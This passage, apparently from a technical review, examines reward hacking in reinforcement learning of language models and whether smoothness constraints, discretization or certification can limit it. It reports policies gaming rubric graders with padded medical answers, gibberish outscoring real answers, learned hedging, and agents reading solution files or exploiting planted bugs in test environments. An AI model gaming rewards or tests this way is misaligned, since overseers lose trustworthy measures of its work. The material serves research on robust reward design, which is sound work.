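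Suppose every extra 20-token sentence raises the score by 0.1, whether or not it helps. The slope is then 0.005 points per token, so 400 extra tokens add 2 points, enough to turn an even match into an 88 percent preference for the longer response. A bound of L = 0.1 is twenty times this slope, so it would have no effect. A bound of 0.0025 would halve the gain, but it would also let the score change by at most 0.0025 points when a one-word edit turns safe advice into dangerous advice.

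*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training on a reward that rises gradually can still make answers much worse. A judge checked medical answers against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Training Qwen3-4B on this reward raised its score on criteria of the same type from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Answers became four times as long, and one first advised calling 911 after 2,165 characters.

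The researchers also measured how the reward responds to small changes. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in reward:

- Paraphrasing the answer without changing its meaning: about +1 point
- Naming a concrete medical item without analyzing it: +7.3 points
- Recommending a needless high-risk test: +0.3 points
- Deleting the most important recommendation: −0.9 points

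A smoothness constraint based on meaning would aim to make the reward stable under paraphrase. This reward was already largely stable before training began, and the policy still exploited it. Part of the problem is that the reward is too flat. Deleting the key recommendation can ruin an answer, but it lowers the score by less than one point. Wang and colleagues describe this error more generally, as an evaluator giving many different behaviors the same score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive equal rewards. A slope limit can't correct this error, because the score would have to change faster.

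Shorter answers didn't solve the problem either. Cutting their length by 42 percent left the physician-criteria score unchanged, and a stronger KL penalty restored it only once the policy had stopped learning. The paper's method, ProRubric, helped by making the reward steeper. It groups the criteria into two to five sets and gives credit for a set only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each set also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. With 30 equally weighted criteria and a plain sum, meeting one more criterion adds 1/30 of the maximum reward, or about 0.03. With at most five sets, the largest carries at least a fifth of the weight, so meeting its last missing criterion can add 0.2 or more.

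ProRubric raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the ordinary score from 32.1 to 35.0. The untrained model still scored much higher on the physician criteria, at 54.1. Paraphrasing changed the ProRubric reward by about one point too, so a test of paraphrase stability would not have distinguished the better reward from the worse one.

### High scores far from the training data

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring texts without requiring them to be readable. It mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a standard benchmark for reward models. Two versions of the search produced gibberish with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts and −3.4 for random tokens. Optimization therefore found particular regions where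 the reward model gives very high scores, not a general tendency to score unfamiliar text highly.

A Lipschitz bound does little here because the gibberish can be so far from the GPT-5 answer. The search allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and gibberish of that length that shares nothing with the GPT-5 answer is 2,048 edits away from it. At that distance, a slope of 0.013 points per edit is enough to produce the 26-point gap. A bound tight enough to exclude this would also keep the scores of any two 100-token answers within 1.3 points of each other, even if one was very good and the other very bad. In one version of the search, the score rose sharply when the reward model read the whole response, so a looser bound may limit part of the increase.

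A KL penalty is better suited to this problem. The researchers switched it off for their search, but in ordinary training the reference policy would almost never produce such text, so the penalty would be large. Smoothing and a KL penalty thus address different errors. A policy can reach a reward spike next to a normal response with very little increase in KL, and it can reach a distant region without any steep change in reward.

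### Perfect ranking with spurious differences

Even small errors between good answers can mislead a policy. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses. They assume that the responses to a prompt fall into a finite number of classes, and that all responses in a class are equally good. Write u(y) for the class of response y, a whole number that is higher for better responses, and r(y) for its score. Two probabilities then describe a reward model, given a tolerance ε below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

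- Discriminative ability: the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when u(a) > u(b)
- Specificity: the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by no more than ε when u(a) = u(b)

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Reward model benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, because they usually assume that one response is better than the others.

The paper illustrates the difference with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament had singles and doubles champions. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on eight candidate names was 83.3 percent, but its specificity was only 25 percent. The corresponding figures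 for another model, ArmoRM, were 58.3 and 18.7 percent at its own tolerance.

Smoothing in edit distance would not fix these scores, because replacing one name with another takes a few edits whether the new name is right or wrong. If it takes four edits and L is 1, the spurious difference between Djokovic and Farah can be at most 4 points instead of 18, but the real difference between Djokovic and Sock can also be at most 4.

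High accuracy doesn't rule out oversensitivity, as a short proof shows. Let the score be

r(y) = s · u(y) + d + η(y), with |η(y)| < s/2,

where s is the gap between neighboring classes, d is a constant and η is the error. The centers of two different classes are at least s apart, and two errors differ by less than s, so the better response always scores higher. At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is therefore 100 percent. But two equally good responses can still differ by almost s.

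If η is spread evenly over its range and ε is measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighboring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). At a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5 percent but specificity is only 19 percent, so the model treats 81 percent of equally good pairs as different. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and the average of the two never exceeds 5/6. With two classes, a single threshold halfway between them brings both to 100 percent. If the errors are normally distributed, no threshold is perfect, but the average is still higher with a threshold than without one. The difference shrinks toward zero as the errors become small relative to s.

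The error η is a fixed function of the response, so it does not average out over training as random noise would, and a policy can learn which phrases raise it. This matters most once the policy answers nearly every prompt correctly, because the rewards in a GRPO group then differ only in η, and normalization magnifies those differences.

### Turning scores into ranks

In practice nobody knows where the classes begin and end, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's own uncertainty. Their algorithm, reward clustering, needs no further training of the reward model and works on the group of responses sampled for a prompt:

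1. Score each response four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2 percent of the network's units on each pass. The spread of the four scores is an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, treating the scores as normally distributed.
3. Group the responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold p* for every pair within a cluster.
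4. Order the clusters by average score and use each cluster's rank as the reward for its members.

The researchers chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts. For Skywork V1 they used Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. With these values, two responses whose scores each have a standard deviation of 3 count as tied if they are 6 points apart, but go into different clusters if they are 7 points apart. The procedure added about 15 percent to training time.

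They first tested it on the part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 where several answers are equally correct. The table shows percentages before and after clustering. The last column is the benchmark's own score, which combines ranking accuracy with the margin between right and wrong answers.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
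| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For all four models, specificity rose but the benchmark score fell. The researchers argue that the score penalizes oversensitivity too little. Which measure matters more depends on the policies that training produces.

To test that under controlled conditions, they built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training comparisons favored the response that followed the instructions. The other 10 or 20 percent paired two responses that were equally correct or equally wrong, and favored the one with hedged wording, such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained on the raw scores first improved at the task and then got worse. When 20 percent of the comparisons were about hedging, these policies hedged heavily and lost accuracy.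 Discretized rewards reduced the hedging and preserved accuracy. Adding another "possibly" usually earns nothing if the response stays in the same cluster, so the policy can't accumulate small gains.

Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10 percent of hedging comparisons and failed badly with 20 percent. Clipping limits the range of the error but leaves small spurious differences within that range.

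The last experiment used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, at two strengths of KL penalty and with three runs per setting. The researchers compared raw and discretized rewards on three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following, 24 comparisons in all. Discretized rewards were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the researchers count the other 14 as unchanged. These are the average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the model scored 47.2 before training:

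| Reward model | Weak KL penalty, raw → discretized | Strong KL penalty, raw → discretized |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

The gains are largest where training on raw scores did the most harm. In four of the eight settings, the policy trained on discretized rewards still ended below its starting point. The drop to 33.4 counts as unchanged only because one failed run raised the standard deviation to 28.3. There is good evidence that discretization prevents some collapses, but three runs per setting are too few to show that it never hurts. All the evidence comes from one base model and one training algorithm.

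### Steps and slopes

Viswanathan and colleagues show that a policy can exploit small differences in score. Their remedy is a step function, which is flat within a class and jumps at each boundary, even though their finding seems to support smoothing. On continuous inputs such as embeddings, a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. In edit distance, its constant is as large as the biggest jump that a single edit can cause. Near a boundary, changing one word can move a response by a full rank. Ranks also depend on the other responses in the group, so the same response can receive different rewards in different groups.

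A Lipschitz bound mainly limits reward differences between responses that are close together. Discretization removes differences between responses with similar scores, however far apart the texts are, but leaves a full step in reward between classes. Against hedging or padding, where the policy gains a little with every added word, discretization works better until the gains add up to a new rank. It also limits the size of an extreme error, but it doesn't stop the faulty response from ranking first. In a group of eight responses, gibberish that leads by 26 points gets the top rank, just as it would if it led by 2,600.

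The conflict disappears if the distance between two responses is the difference between their true classes, |u(a) − u(b)|. Equally good responses are then 0 apart, so any Lipschitz reward must score them equally. The raw reward model gives some of them different scores, so it isn't Lipschitz for any L. Neighboring classes are 1 apart, so a reward that rises by one rank per class is Lipschitz with L = 1. Smoothness and discretization would then lead to the same reward, but computing this distance requires knowing the true reward.

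Flat regions can also slow learning, as Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge, because the policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same rank. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary reward models, whose scores became nearly identical late in training. They took the opposite approach, updating the reward model during training with a loss term meant to spread out the scores within a group. The full method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, by 5.2 to 8.0 percent. The two results are compatible if, as Viswanathan and colleagues suggest, score differences help when they separate good responses from bad ones but do harm when they separate equally good ones.

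*ReDit* reports that discrete rewards can cause unstable gradients and slow convergence, and adds random noise to them. With the noise, training reached about the same performance as ordinary GRPO in roughly a tenth of the steps. Unlike η, this noise doesn't depend on the wording of the response, so a policy can't learn to produce more of it. If the noise averages zero, the expected reward is still a step function, even though training is smoother.

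Discrete scores can also be noisy. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) found that when language models grade on a scale such as 1 to 10, their grades vary with the wording of their instructions and with chance. One unlucky grade can distort the average and standard deviation that GRPO uses for the whole group. Rounding a score into classes therefore doesn't guarantee that equally good responses get equal rewards.

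### Graders that are programs

Smoothness constraints on learned reward models do not apply when the grader is an ordinary program. Developers use unit tests, answer checkers and other programs to grade code, mathematics and many tasks given to AI agents. These programs have no trained parameters to smooth, and abrupt changes in their scores are often correct, since one wrong character can break working software.

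Policies can also exploit graders that are programs. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a dataset that uses programs to check formatting and word-use rules and assign rewards. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, while the median response on validation prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, it was 18 words. Some responses contained little more than the required words, and later ones included empty section headings and a single phrase repeated at length. The programs checked their rules accurately, but none of the rules required the policy to do the task.

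Rule-based metrics can also have gentle slopes. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording, with a reward for matching a reference list. The metric ignored synonyms, so adding them did not lower the score, and each extra word was another chance of a match. The model learned to produce long lists. *AffectGPT-RL* then added length penalties. One of them equals 1 for a list no longer than the reference and then falls in inverse proportion to the list's length, so a list four times as long as the reference gets 0.25.

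Agents can also exploit flaws in the environment itself. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted such flaws in 21 text games and automatically recorded whether agents used them. The flaws included files containing the solution, bugs in the game's code, and files with the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, agents used a planted flaw in 17.2 percent of trials on average, from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments with five models, the rate generally rose as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero. None of these experiments involved a reward model, so smoothing one could not have changed the results.

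Partial credit, such as rewarding the share of tests that pass, would make a program's score more gradual. It would not help against an agent that reads the answer file or rewrites the tests, because the agent then changes what the grader measures. Preventing that requires access controls and better-designed tasks.

The fix in *LIFT* does reintroduce a learned model into the reward. Goldstein and colleagues built a training set in which most of the reward depends on whether the response covers the requested content, and a policy trained on it did not collapse into short answers. The topics differed from those in IFTrain, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, though a version with similarly formatted prompts also trained normally. A program can't check content, so a language model, Gemma-4-31b, judges it. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators with an F1 score of 0.73, where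 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge's mistakes are now part of the reward, so for the content part, how the error varies across responses matters again.

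## How can a reward model be made smooth, and what can be certified?

Developers can limit the slope of a learned reward model in several ways, even though it often has billions of parameters. A unit test has no trained parameters to smooth. The methods differ most in what they let developers prove. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 review of neural networks with built-in slope limits, distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A model is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters its decision, and certifiable if a computation can prove this. A network can be robust even when no one can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but the changes it provably withstands may be tiny.

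The table lists the main methods, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Method | What it limits | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints on layers | Slope at every input | A Lipschitz constant |
| Randomized smoothing | Slope of a score averaged over noise | A Lipschitz constant for the exact average, which developers can only estimate |
| Gradient penalty | Slope at sampled inputs | Nothing |
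| Adversarial training | Errors that an attack finds near training examples | Nothing |
| Paraphrase-consistency training | Score differences between sampled paraphrases | Nothing |

### Bounding every layer

A neural network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If one layer can double a distance and the next can triple it, together they can multiply it by at most 6. For a linear layer, the constant in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so a network of normalized linear layers and ReLUs has a constant of at most 1. Multiplying the final score by L gives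 a reward model with a constant of at most L.

The same multiplication usually gives a useless bound for a network already trained in the ordinary way. Ten layers with spectral norms of 3, for example, give a bound of 59,049. The true constant may be much smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues describe slower methods that find tighter bounds, including one that computes exact constants for small ReLU networks. But a tighter bound doesn't make the network itself smoother, so developers who want a smoother network have to impose the constraint during training.

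Most designs aim for orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so keep the product close to the true constant. Brau and colleagues group the designs by where the constraint acts. Parseval networks add a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix, which brings the weights near orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Other designs train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula whose result always satisfies the constraint. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every θ. A third group changes the optimizer so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

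Software errors can invalidate a guarantee that is mathematically correct. Many programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the guarantee. If each of 50 layers has a true norm of 1.01 but is estimated at 1, the real bound is 1.64 times the reported one. Brau and colleagues also describe an audit of GloRo, a method for training certified classifiers. The audit found flaws in the reference implementation that let it certify a model as robust on 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance.

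### Why attention has no global bound

Reward models for text are usually transformers, and the layer-by-layer method fails on their attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of that token's query vector with every token's key vector, then applies the softmax function to make these scores positive and sum to 1. Queries and keys both depend on the input, so each score multiplies one part of the input by another, and its slope grows as the input grows.

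A small example shows this. Let three tokens be the single numbers 0, t and −t, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The first token's scores with all three tokens are 0, so each gets a weight of one third, and the output is 0. If the first token rises from 0 to a small number h, its scores with the other two become ht and −ht, and weight shifts from −t to t. The output rises by about

h · (2t² + 1) / 3.

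The slope is 67 when t is 10 and 6,667 when t is 100. No constant L bounds the slope for every t, so the layer isn't Lipschitz. Luo and colleagues credit the general proof to Kim and colleagues (2021).

Real token vectors have limited size, so a finite bound holds over the inputs a reward model can receive, but it is too large to use. For 1,000 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, one formula in Luo's review gives a constant for one layer of about 120 when the inputs lie within a radius of 1 and about 11,000 when the radius is 10. Even if the inputs to 24 such layers all stayed within the smaller radius, the product of their constants would be about 10⁵⁰.

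Attention is only one of the parts that would have to change. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example above, a token 10 away then gets a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the slope stays below 1.7 for every t. Queries and keys must use the same weight matrix, so that each token is at distance zero from itself and distant tokens can't dominate the average. The resulting bound doesn't depend on how large the input values are, but it still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n · log n, so going from 100 tokens to 1,000 makes it almost five times as large.

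Layer normalization, another standard part of a transformer, divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Its slope grows without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero. Implementations typically add a constant such as 10⁻⁵ to the variance, which caps the slope at about 316 per layer, but two such layers in a row still allow a factor of 100,000. LipsFormer, a transformer design that Luo and colleagues describe, subtracts the mean but skips the division. It also scales down each layer's output before a residual connection adds it to the layer's input. Without this scaling, a residual connection around a layer with constant 1 can double a distance, so 24 of them allow a factor of nearly 17 million. If each output is multiplied by 0.1, the factor is at most 1.1²⁴, or about 10.

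Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. A developer could constrain only the final layer, which turns the transformer's output vector into a score. If this layer is a single weight vector, its Lipschitz constant is the length of that vector. But this constraint only limits how fast the score changes as the output vector moves, and changing one token in the response can move the output vector a long way.

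### Averaging the score over noise

Randomized smoothing works with any reward model, including a transformer. Instead of scoring an input u once, the developer adds random noise many times and averages the scores. Let r be a reward whose values span a range R, let Z be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed reward is

r̂(u) = E[r(u + sZ)].

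A standard identity for normal distributions gives its slope in the direction of any unit vector v:

slope = (1/s) · E[r(u + sZ) · (v·Z)].

Since v·Z averages zero, subtracting the midpoint of the range from r doesn't change this expectation. What remains of r lies between −R/2 and R/2. The number v·Z is itself standard normal, and its absolute value averages √(2/π). The slope is therefore at most (1/s) · (R/2) · √(2/π), so the smoothed reward has a Lipschitz constant of at most

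R / (s√(2π)), or about 0.4 · R/s.

If the scores span 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the constant is at most about 2. Two inputs 0.5 apart can then differ by at most 1 point after smoothing, even if their original scores were 10 points apart. This bound holds however jagged the original reward is. If the original reward jumps by R across a flat boundary, the slope of the smoothed reward reaches the bound at that boundary, so no smaller constant works for every reward.

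Brau and colleagues cite a stronger result for scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Applying the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution to the smoothed scores gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/s. This implies the bound above and gives a tighter one near the ends of the scale. At a smoothed score of 0.99, the slope can be at most 0.027/s instead of 0.4/s, so a response that already scores near the maximum can gain little from small changes.

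For text, the noise has to be added to the token embeddings. A 100-token response with 4,096 numbers per token has 409,600 coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate typically moves the input a distance of about 1,280, but the bound of 2 points per unit is useful only for distances of a few units. The reward model would have to tell good responses from bad ones using inputs that don't resemble any text.

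Deleting tokens at random avoids this problem. The developer deletes each token independently with probability p, scores the remaining text, and averages the scores over many random deletions. Suppose two responses differ by one token edit and undergo the same deletions. With probability p, the edited token is deleted and the remaining texts are identical. Otherwise, their scores differ by at most R. One edit can therefore change the average score by at most (1 − p) · R. With p = 0.9 and scores from 0 to 1, this guarantees L = 0.1 in edit distance for any reward model, including a transformer. However, the reward model then scores a 100-token answer from only about ten of its tokens at a time.

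Nobody can compute these averages exactly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that certifying one image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations, with a false certificate rate below 0.1 percent. A reward model would need a similar number. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating an average on a 10-point scale to within 0.1 with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 38,000 evaluations. Training a policy takes far fewer, because if each update is proportional to the reward, even one noisy evaluation per response moves the policy toward the smoothed reward on average. The developer must draw fresh noise each time, because a policy can learn to exploit fixed noise.

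### Penalizing slopes at sampled points

A gradient penalty is much cheaper. During training, the developer computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input and adds a term to the loss when the gradient is too long. The best-known version, which Luo and colleagues trace to work on image generators in 2017, is the average over training inputs of

(‖∇r(u)‖ − 1)².

This formula penalizes slopes below 1 as well as slopes above 1, because it is meant to produce a function whose slope is close to 1. A smooth reward model requires only an upper limit on the slope, so a developer could set the penalty to zero whenever the slope is below the chosen limit.

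The penalty applies only at points sampled during training. Suppose narrow spikes occupy one millionth of the region being sampled. A run with 100,000 samples then has less than a 10 percent chance of landing on a spike, and the penalty can reach zero with every spike intact. A policy that draws many more samples and makes high-scoring ones more likely has a much better chance of finding the spikes. The developer can sample from the current policy instead of the original data, but each update changes what the policy produces.

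Gradients have a further limitation for text, because they describe how the reward changes when an embedding moves by a tiny amount, while a policy replaces whole tokens, which moves the embedding much farther. The reward can be flat around two tokens' embeddings and still rise by 5 points from one to the other. Penalizing the gradient at points along the line between the two embeddings would catch some of these jumps, but it would also train the reward model on inputs that correspond to no text.

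### Training on altered responses

Adversarial training searches for a small change to an input that makes the model err, then trains the model on the changed input. The goal is to minimize the worst loss within a set distance of each training example. For a reward model, an attack might edit the rejected response until it outscores the chosen one, and the model would then be trained to score the chosen one higher. The search can miss the worst case, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst loss.

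That is why the method gives no guarantee, however well it performs. Brau and colleagues cite an image classifier that reached 74 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after training on 300 million generated images. A stronger attack could lower that figure. The review describes researchers repeatedly proposing defenses that stop the known attacks, then seeing better attacks weaken them. Reinforcement learning on a reward model is a new attack, and it usually makes far more attempts than the attack used in training.

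Paraphrase-consistency training penalizes the reward model for giving different scores to two responses with the same meaning, for example by adding (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² to the loss. This comes closer than the other methods to measuring distance by meaning, but it depends on accurate paraphrases. If a language model writes them and changes the meaning by mistake, the reward model learns to ignore a real difference.

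A low average penalty also doesn't rule out large exceptions. If the squared difference averages 0.01 over 10,000 pairs, the squares add up to 100, so one pair could differ by 10 points while all the others match. Policy optimization searches for such exceptions, so only training policies against a reward model can show whether these methods help.

### What a certificate means for two responses

Suppose that response y leads response z by a margin m under a reward model with Lipschitz constant L. If someone changes z into z′, its score can rise by at most L times the distance between them. To overtake y, the lower response must therefore move at least

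m / L.

A lead of 3 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 95 percent. With L = 0.1 per token edit, no rewrite of z with fewer than 30 edits can score as high as y. If both responses may change, the 30 edits are their combined total. Unlike L itself, m/L doesn't depend on the units of the score.

Certificates for image classifiers use nearly the same formula. The network gives each class a score, and m is the highest score minus the second highest. The same change to the image can lower one score while raising the other, so the certified radius in Euclidean distance is m/(√2 · L) instead of m/L.

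A large lead certifies only a small radius unless the Lipschitz constant L is also small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's winning class led by 10.2 points, but this lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. A small constant isn't enough by itself, because the network's leads may be small too. Developers therefore train such networks with losses that keep rewarding a larger lead until it reaches the size needed for the chosen radius.

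A certificate proves that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a reward model with L = 0.1 scores gibberish 26 points above a good answer, the good answer would need at least 260 edits to overtake it, and the guarantee applies to this wrong ranking just as it would to a right one. Certificates also cover attackers who start from a given input and can change it only slightly, whereas a policy has no fixed starting point and no limit on edits. A certificate can therefore limit exploitation by a policy only near responses that already have a correct, low score.

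### Certified accuracy on images

Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and whose predicted class provably stays the same under any change to the input within a stated radius. LipNeXt, a January 2026 design by Hu and colleagues, had higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks in nearly all of their comparisons.

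The network has no attention or convolutions. Its weight matrices stay orthogonal because the optimizer multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix at each step. Computing that matrix exactly is slow, so the optimizer uses the first few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. The network combines information from neighboring positions by shifting some of its channels one position in each direction. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges, only such shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

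The table gives the best LipNeXt results in percent. The radius is the Euclidean distance between images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test set | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
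| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, small radius | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, large radius | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet rows are separate networks, each trained for its own radius. The CIFAR networks also learned from synthetic images, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the largest radius from 43.3 to 54.9 percent for the same 256-million-parameter design. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, while doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its constant depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

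These radii are small. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and a distance of 36/255 is enough to change one of them by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or all of them by about 0.65 of a level, which nobody would notice. Two images that differ by a quarter of the brightness scale at every number are 13.9 apart, almost a hundred times as far. An image generator in training can change the whole picture, so a certificate of this size would stop it from fooling the reward model with invisible noise but would not cover changes to the composition, style or subject.

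### Certified accuracy on text

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, the first method to give text classifiers guaranteed limits in edit distance that take only one evaluation per text to certify. LipsLev counts edits in characters instead of tokens.

The bound is the product of three factors. The first is the largest change that a single edit can make to the sequence of character embeddings. The second is the most that the convolutional layer can amplify this change. Each character falls within several overlapping windows, so this factor adds up the norms of the weight matrices for all the positions in a window. The third is the distance between the output weights of the two classes being compared. The researchers connect the layers using a version of edit distance that also works for sequences of vectors.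 During training, they divide each layer's output by its factor, so that one edit changes the lead of one class over another by at most 1.

On AG-News, which sorts news texts into four topics, the best version classified 74.80 percent of the texts correctly. It could certify 38.80 percent against one character edit and 13.93 percent against two. Much of the drop comes from a loose bound. When the researchers checked every possible single edit by brute force, more than 85,000 variants for some texts, they found that 62.07 percent of the texts were classified correctly under all of them. The certificate missed more than a third of these texts, but it took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for brute force. Brute force was too slow for two edits. The strongest two-edit attack they tried left 46.47 percent of the texts correctly classified, so the share that is safe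 against any two edits is between 13.93 and 46.47 percent.

Results vary widely between datasets. On SST-2, a set of short movie-review excerpts, no version certified more than 2 percent of excerpts against two edits. On a set of real and fake news articles, one version had 95.9 percent accuracy on unedited articles and certified 88.9 percent of articles against one edit, 24.1 percent against five and 4.3 percent against ten.

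Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared the hard constraint with a penalty on the same computed bound. These are results on SST-2:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Bound on Lipschitz constant | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2 | 129.1 | 0.0 |
| Weak penalty | 86.2 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Medium penalty | 81.6 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| Strong penalty | 57.5 | 0.1 | 34.1 |
| Hard constraint | 66.6 | 1.0 | 7.2 |

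The medium penalty cut the constant by a factor of nearly 15, but almost nothing could be certified, presumably because the margins shrank along with the slope. The 34.1 percent in the fourth row is misleading. A classifier that gives every text the same label is right on 55.7 percent of this set, and no edit can change its answer. The strong penalty pushed the network toward that solution. A reward model that gives every response the same score would also be perfectly smooth, but a policy would learn nothing from it.

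Random deletion gave mixed results on the same classifiers. With 90 percent of characters deleted and 5,000 evaluations per text, clean accuracy on AG-News fell from 74.80 to 48.20 percent, and only 4.60 percent of texts were certified against one edit. On SST-2, random deletion certified 22.40 percent of texts, compared with 14.57 percent for LipsLev with the same network. The random deletion certificates have a 5 percent risk of error.

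All of these classifiers have a single convolutional layer, and adding more layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. The researchers list three obstacles to certifying transformers: attention has no global Lipschitz bound, transformers perform poorly on character-level input, and with a tokenizer, the usual alternative, a one-character edit can change how the text is split into tokens. The first and third obstacles apply to a reward model built on a current language model.

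The AG-News texts average roughly 240 characters, so two edits change less than 1 percent of a text. Replacing one word often takes more than two edits. A policy generates every response from scratch, and two answers to the same prompt can differ in most of their characters. Rewriting a 240-character answer completely can take 240 edits, which is 120 times the larger AG-News radius of two edits.

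Certifying a larger radius would also make the reward model less sensitive to small edits that reverse the meaning. Suppose a bad answer scores 3 points below a good one, and the developer wants proof that the policy can't close the gap by changing up to 100 tokens. L must be at most 0.03 per token edit, so the reward model would predict at most a 50.7 percent preference for safe medical advice over a dangerous version that differs by one token.

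## What does smoothness cost in accuracy and expressive power?

A reward model often has to separate two answers that differ by a single token. For example, a correct solution might end in "42" and an otherwise identical wrong one in "43". If the reward model has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 per token edit, their scores differ by at most 0.5, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the model can prefer the correct solution with a probability of at most 0.62. A 95 percent preference requires a gap of log 19, or 2.94 points, so the constant must be at least 2.94. But the same constant applies to every edit, so it would allow the scores of two answers 200 edits apart to differ by as much as 589 points.

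| Preference wanted for the correct answer | L needed per edit | Difference permitted over 200 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 40 |
| 62% | 0.50 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 220 |
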